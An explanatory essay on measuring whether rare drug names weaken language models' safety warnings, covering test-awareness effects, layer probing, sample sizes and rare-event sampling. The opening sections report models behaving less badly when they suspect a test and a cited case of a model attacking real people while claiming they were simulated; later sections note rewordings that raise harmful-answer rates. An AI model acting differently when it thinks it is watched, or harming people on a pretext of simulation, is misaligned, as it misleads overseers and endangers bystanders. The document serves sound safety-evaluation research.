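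These numbers can illustrate what suspicion might do to a study of rare situations. Suppose a model behaves badly in 34% of rare situations when it suspects nothing and in 7% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of staged cases, the study will measure:

$$0.96\times 7\%+0.04\times 34\%\approx 8\%$$

The true rate in ordinary use would be about four times as high. If the model suspected nothing in familiar situations and behaved badly in 10% of them, the study would make the rare situations look safer than the familiar ones. The comparison would be fairer if the model were equally suspicious in both groups, but the results might still not apply to ordinary use. Looking only at cases where the model suspected nothing wouldn't help much, because they would make up 4% of the total and might differ from the rest in other ways.

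Suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make behavior worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a cybersecurity test during which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

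For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior in a suspected test is weaker evidence, because the model might act differently if it thought the consequences were real. More realistic tests should help, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that imitates the settings in which people use models. But a real situation can also seem implausible. A model might think the injured crewmate, the warfarin and the four days to port were invented for a test, and answer the cook as if the consequences weren't real.

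## How could the effect of rarity be separated from difficulty?

No published study appears to have measured all three parts of the hypothesis: how common a concept was in training, the layer at which a model works it out, and how safely the model then behaves. Azizi and colleagues varied a model's depth and measured its refusals, but did not compare common requests with rare ones. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* compares frequent and rare words layer by layer, but does not deal with safety.

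*What's in a Name?* comes closest. The researchers took real drug names and replaced the ending, the rest of the name or both with nonsense. They related OLMo 3's knowledge of whole names to its public training data. They also swapped internal states and found that familiar endings have their effect in the early and middle layers. This doesn't show whether a model needs more layers for a rare drug name than for a common one. The risky behavior they tested, treating an invented drug as real, was also different.

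An experiment built on the warfarin question could measure all three. An answer would count as a failure if it didn't warn about bleeding. Researchers should record separately whether the answer sends the user to a pharmacist, because a referral also protects the user.

### Two names for the same drug

Each pair of requests would differ only in the name of the painkiller, with Advil in one and an obscure brand of ibuprofen in the other. Naproxen and diclofenac also raise the risk of bleeding, so more pairs could use their brands.

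*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) used a similar design to test grammar. The researchers generated pairs of correct and incorrect sentences for 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, with 1,000 pairs at each of three levels of word frequency. Seven base models gave the correct sentence a higher probability in 77.5% of pairs with common words and 76.0% of pairs with the rarest. But when the researchers asked models directly whether sentences were acceptable, accuracy on one test of passive verbs fell from 91% to 76%. That test requires knowing, for example, that people can readjust something but can't flounce it. Accuracy mostly changed little on tests of agreement, such as choosing between "this" and "these". Rarity lowered accuracy most where the answer depended on knowing a particular word, as it does in the warfarin question.

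Three native speakers judged some of the same sentences. On the contrasts where the models got worse, the speakers' accuracy also fell, from 97.7% to 87.7%, and they couldn't decide on 33% of pairs, up from 16%. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two speakers had judged as intended, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. More than a third of the apparent effect of rarity came from sentences that people also found doubtful. In the medicine experiment, pharmacists with a reference book could answer both versions of each request, and researchers could drop the pairs on which the pharmacists disagree.

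Comparing two brand names is harder than comparing a brand name with a generic name, but it mostly keeps the choice of name from revealing who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted the names that models used for psychiatric drugs. Among answers that mentioned sertraline, 17% used the brand name Zoloft when clinicians asked and 35% when patients asked for themselves. If models associate brand names with patients, they might also warn more often when a prompt contains one.

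Wording also affects how a model responds. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was less than one in a million for the original request and 19% for the riskiest rewrite. Both names should therefore be tested in the same set of wordings, perhaps 15. These should look like ordinary messages, since a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

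A third version of each request would use an invented name. If the model warns about bleeding in 85% of those requests, the mention of warfarin triggers most of its warnings, and the brand name can make only a small difference.

### Counts from the training data

White and Arase estimated word frequency from other collections of text, and list this as a limitation. With a model such as OLMo 3, researchers can count what the model actually read. Four counts matter for each brand:

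- how many documents contain the name
- how many state that it contains ibuprofen
- how many mention it together with warfarin
- how many state that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin.

The last count is the same for every ibuprofen brand, so it can't explain a difference between them, but the third count can. If "Advil" and "warfarin" often appear together, the model may repeat the usual warning without working out what Advil contains. The experiment should therefore include some well-known brands that seldom appear near "warfarin".

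A document can name a drug and a disease without stating a fact about the two. Rayeed and colleagues had a language model classify the sentences they found, and checked its judgments against those of four people. They also searched each drug's Wikipedia article for unrelated diseases, which turned up in about 1% of cases. A warning can be rare in one part of the training data and common in another. Official US drug labels, for example, cover contraindications about as often as benefits, unlike Wikipedia and research abstracts.

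### Knowledge, caution and difficulty

Researchers would need to ask the model many times, in separate conversations, what each brand contains and whether that ingredient is safe with warfarin. If the model names the ingredient in only 90% of attempts, ignorance alone could explain missing warnings in the other 10%. Even 30 correct answers out of 30 are compatible with an error rate of almost 10%, although combining results for many brands gives a more precise estimate.

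Many names would fail this check. In a multiple-choice test in *What's in a Name?*, OLMo 3 7B did not reliably distinguish 384 of 653 real drug names from nonsense. The model would probably do worse on brand names, because their endings seldom reveal the ingredient. The obscure brands that pass are also the ones the model knows best. Researchers should therefore report results for all pairs, to show how much risk users face, and separately for the pairs the model knows, to test whether anything besides ignorance makes the model less reliable.

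Each request also needs a harmless counterpart, such as one where the user takes the allergy medicine loratadine instead of warfarin and needs no special warning about bleeding. Comparing the model's responses to both requests would show whether an obscure brand changes how readily the model warns (its criterion) or how well it tells the two situations apart (its sensitivity).

Researchers can vary difficulty independently of rarity. In an easy version, the user mentions warfarin in the sentence before the question. In a hard version, warfarin is one of ten medicines the user listed several messages earlier. If difficulty alone causes the failures, the model should do equally well with the common and rare names in the easy version. A gap in that version would point to rarity.

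It would also help to test brands at several levels of frequency. Singh and colleagues did this with words, comparing losses within their list of rare words as well as between rare and common words. If warnings were missing more often with each tenfold drop in a brand's count, the pattern would be unlikely to come from peculiarities of a few obscure names.

### When the ingredient becomes readable

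Resolution depth applies to the words a model outputs, so researchers would need another measure for a name in its input. They could train a classifier at each layer to identify the ingredient from the vector at the name's last token. The training set should include rare brands, because classifiers trained only on common brands might work better on those simply because of their training. They would then test the classifiers on brands left out of the training set and record the first layer whose classifier reliably identifies ibuprofen.

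To test whether the ingredient appears too late to affect the warning, researchers could compare the layer where it first appears with the last layer at which the name still affects the warning. They could find that last layer by blocking later tokens' access to the name from a given layer onward.

To test cause, researchers would run the Advil request, save the vector at the end of "Advil" at some layer and insert it at the end of the obscure name at the same layer. They would also have to block access to the obscure name's earlier pieces, which later tokens could otherwise still read. If $W$ is the share of answers with a warning, the swap restores this fraction of the gap:

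$$R=\frac{W_{\text{swapped}}-W_{\text{rare}}}{W_{\text{common}}-W_{\text{rare}}}$$

If the model warns 95% of the time for Advil, 85% for the obscure brand and 93% after the swap, $R$ is 0.8. The reverse swap should make the model warn less often about Advil. As a control, swapping in a vector from a well-known medicine that doesn't raise the risk of bleeding should not restore the warning.

A successful swap shows that the model's internal state at the name matters, but it doesn't show what was wrong with that state. The next table shows how three further measurements could distinguish between the possible explanations.

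| Explanation | Ingredient at the obscure name | Effect of strengthening the ingredient signal in an early layer | Effect of moving the name's own later vector to an early layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late processing | Readable only in later layers | Little, since there is hardly any signal yet | Restores the warning |
| Weak signal | Faint from an early layer | Restores the warning | Probably restores the warning |
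| Gap in safety training | Clear at the usual layer | Little | Little |
| Missing knowledge | Never readable | None | None |

Real results would probably be less tidy, since a name can have several of these problems at once. Another check is whether the model omits the warning just as often after writing "this brand contains ibuprofen". If it does, late processing of the name can't be the reason.

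### How many requests it takes

Suppose the model warns users 95% of the time for common names and 90% for rare ones. By the usual standards, a study should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of requests needed in each group is:

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

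$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, and $\bar p$ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. For rates of 95% and 90%, the numerator is about 1.086 and the denominator is 0.0025, so $n$ is 435. Detecting a smaller gap between the rates takes far more requests.

| Warning rates compared | Requests per group |
|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | about 140 |
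| 95% and 90% | 435 |
| 95% and 93% | about 2,200 |
| 95% and 94% | about 8,200 |

The formula assumes independent requests, but 15 wordings about the same brand are not independent. If the results for one brand have a correlation of $\rho$ and each brand appears in $m$ requests, the total number of requests has to grow by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of $\rho$. It tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four close variants, and the correlation within groups was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the 12 best models. At those values, 435 requests become roughly 980 to 1,650, or 66 to 110 obscure brands with 15 wordings each. If more than half of the names fail the knowledge check, researchers would have to start with well over 130 names.

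Pairing the requests reduces the number needed. If the model omits the warning only for the rare name in 7% of pairs and only for the common name in 2%, about 280 independent pairs would be enough to detect the same five-point gap.

### Setting the frequency by design

Even well-matched brands differ in more than frequency. A famous brand may be older, have a shorter name and be sold in more countries. Researchers could avoid this problem by training small models from scratch and choosing at random how often each name occurs.

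For example, researchers could invent 400 brand names, assign each an ingredient, and have each name appear 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times in the training text. Half of the names at each level would also appear in the safety training. If safety behaviors are as reliable for names that occur 10 times as for names that occur 10,000 times when both appear in the safety training, the gap comes from that training. If they remain less reliable for the rarer names, researchers could vary the number of layers while keeping the number of weights about the same. If late processing causes the gap, deeper models should narrow it.

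The models that run the same layers in a loop offer an easier test because researchers can change their depth after training. Extra loops should help most with rare names if the models' representations of those names settle late in the computation. Deleting layers from an ordinary model is a poor substitute for running fewer loops, because Azizi and colleagues found that it removed the ability to answer before the ability to refuse, while running fewer loops did the opposite.

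The main drawback is that the models are small. They store rare words weakly, so they may fail from lack of knowledge where a larger model would not, and they can't reason as well before answering.

Researchers could run another test on existing data with little extra work. Zhang and colleagues took many of the words they scored for refusal from wordfreq, a software library that also gives each word's frequency, so researchers could check whether rarer words score lower than equally alarming common ones. They could start with the 561 words that the published table already marks as coming from a list of offensive terms. Measurement error is unlikely to hide a strong relationship, because scores from two separate sets of prompts ranked the words almost identically (a correlation of 0.95).

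A relationship between frequency and score would still not show that rare words weaken refusals in real requests. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words in natural prompts, the difference in score between the original word and its replacement hardly predicted how much refusal changed (correlations of −0.05 to 0.16).

### Rare answers to ordinary questions

All of these tests concern rare inputs. Dangerous answers that a model gives very rarely to the plain Advil question are a separate problem. If the model fails a fifth of the time on an obscure brand, 15 attempts have a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure, so the hard part is thinking of the brand. Everyone knows to ask the Advil question, but its rare failures are hard to find because hardly anyone can ask it often enough to see one.

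A clean record also proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 answers without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million answers without a failure.

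Repeated sampling reveals rare failures. Angell and colleagues gave five chat models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose its most probable next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they used importance sampling. They altered the model to make harmful answers more common, sampled $k$ answers from the altered version and corrected for the change:

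$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of answer $x_i$ under the original and the altered model, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If 30% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and those answers are on average 1/3,000 as probable under the original, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It works less well when the altered model fails in different ways from the original.

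Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 reliably by direct sampling can take about a million samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the original model, but they pause partly written answers at intervals, copy those that seem to be heading toward a failure, and drop some of the others. Each answer has a weight, which they divide among its copies. A partial answer with a weight of 0.01 might become ten copies with a weight of 0.001 each. If two of those copies end in failure, they add 0.002 to the estimated failure rate. Bad guesses about which answers are heading toward a failure make the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average.

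In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied rare inputs that make a model choose a particular token, with probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as a one-in-a-million event could consist of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. In tests on very small models, it was often more accurate than the best earlier method, which tended to overestimate the risk. They point out that overestimates may be preferable when missing a catastrophic failure would be much worse than a false alarm.

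None of these methods corrects for a judge's errors. If the judge wrongly marks a warning as missing in one of every 1,000 answers, its mistakes will outnumber real failures that occur once in 100,000.

Even common cases can look more reliable than they are. The top five models in *Humanity's First Exam* got 96–98% of answers right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required 16 correct answers, four for each of the four variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. If errors were independent and occurred 3% of the time, only about 61% of these groups of 16 would have passed, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right. These rates are not typical of easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least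 one model had gotten wrong. But a study of obscure brands would still need to repeat its Advil questions just as often, or researchers might attribute failures to rarity when they also occur with familiar names.
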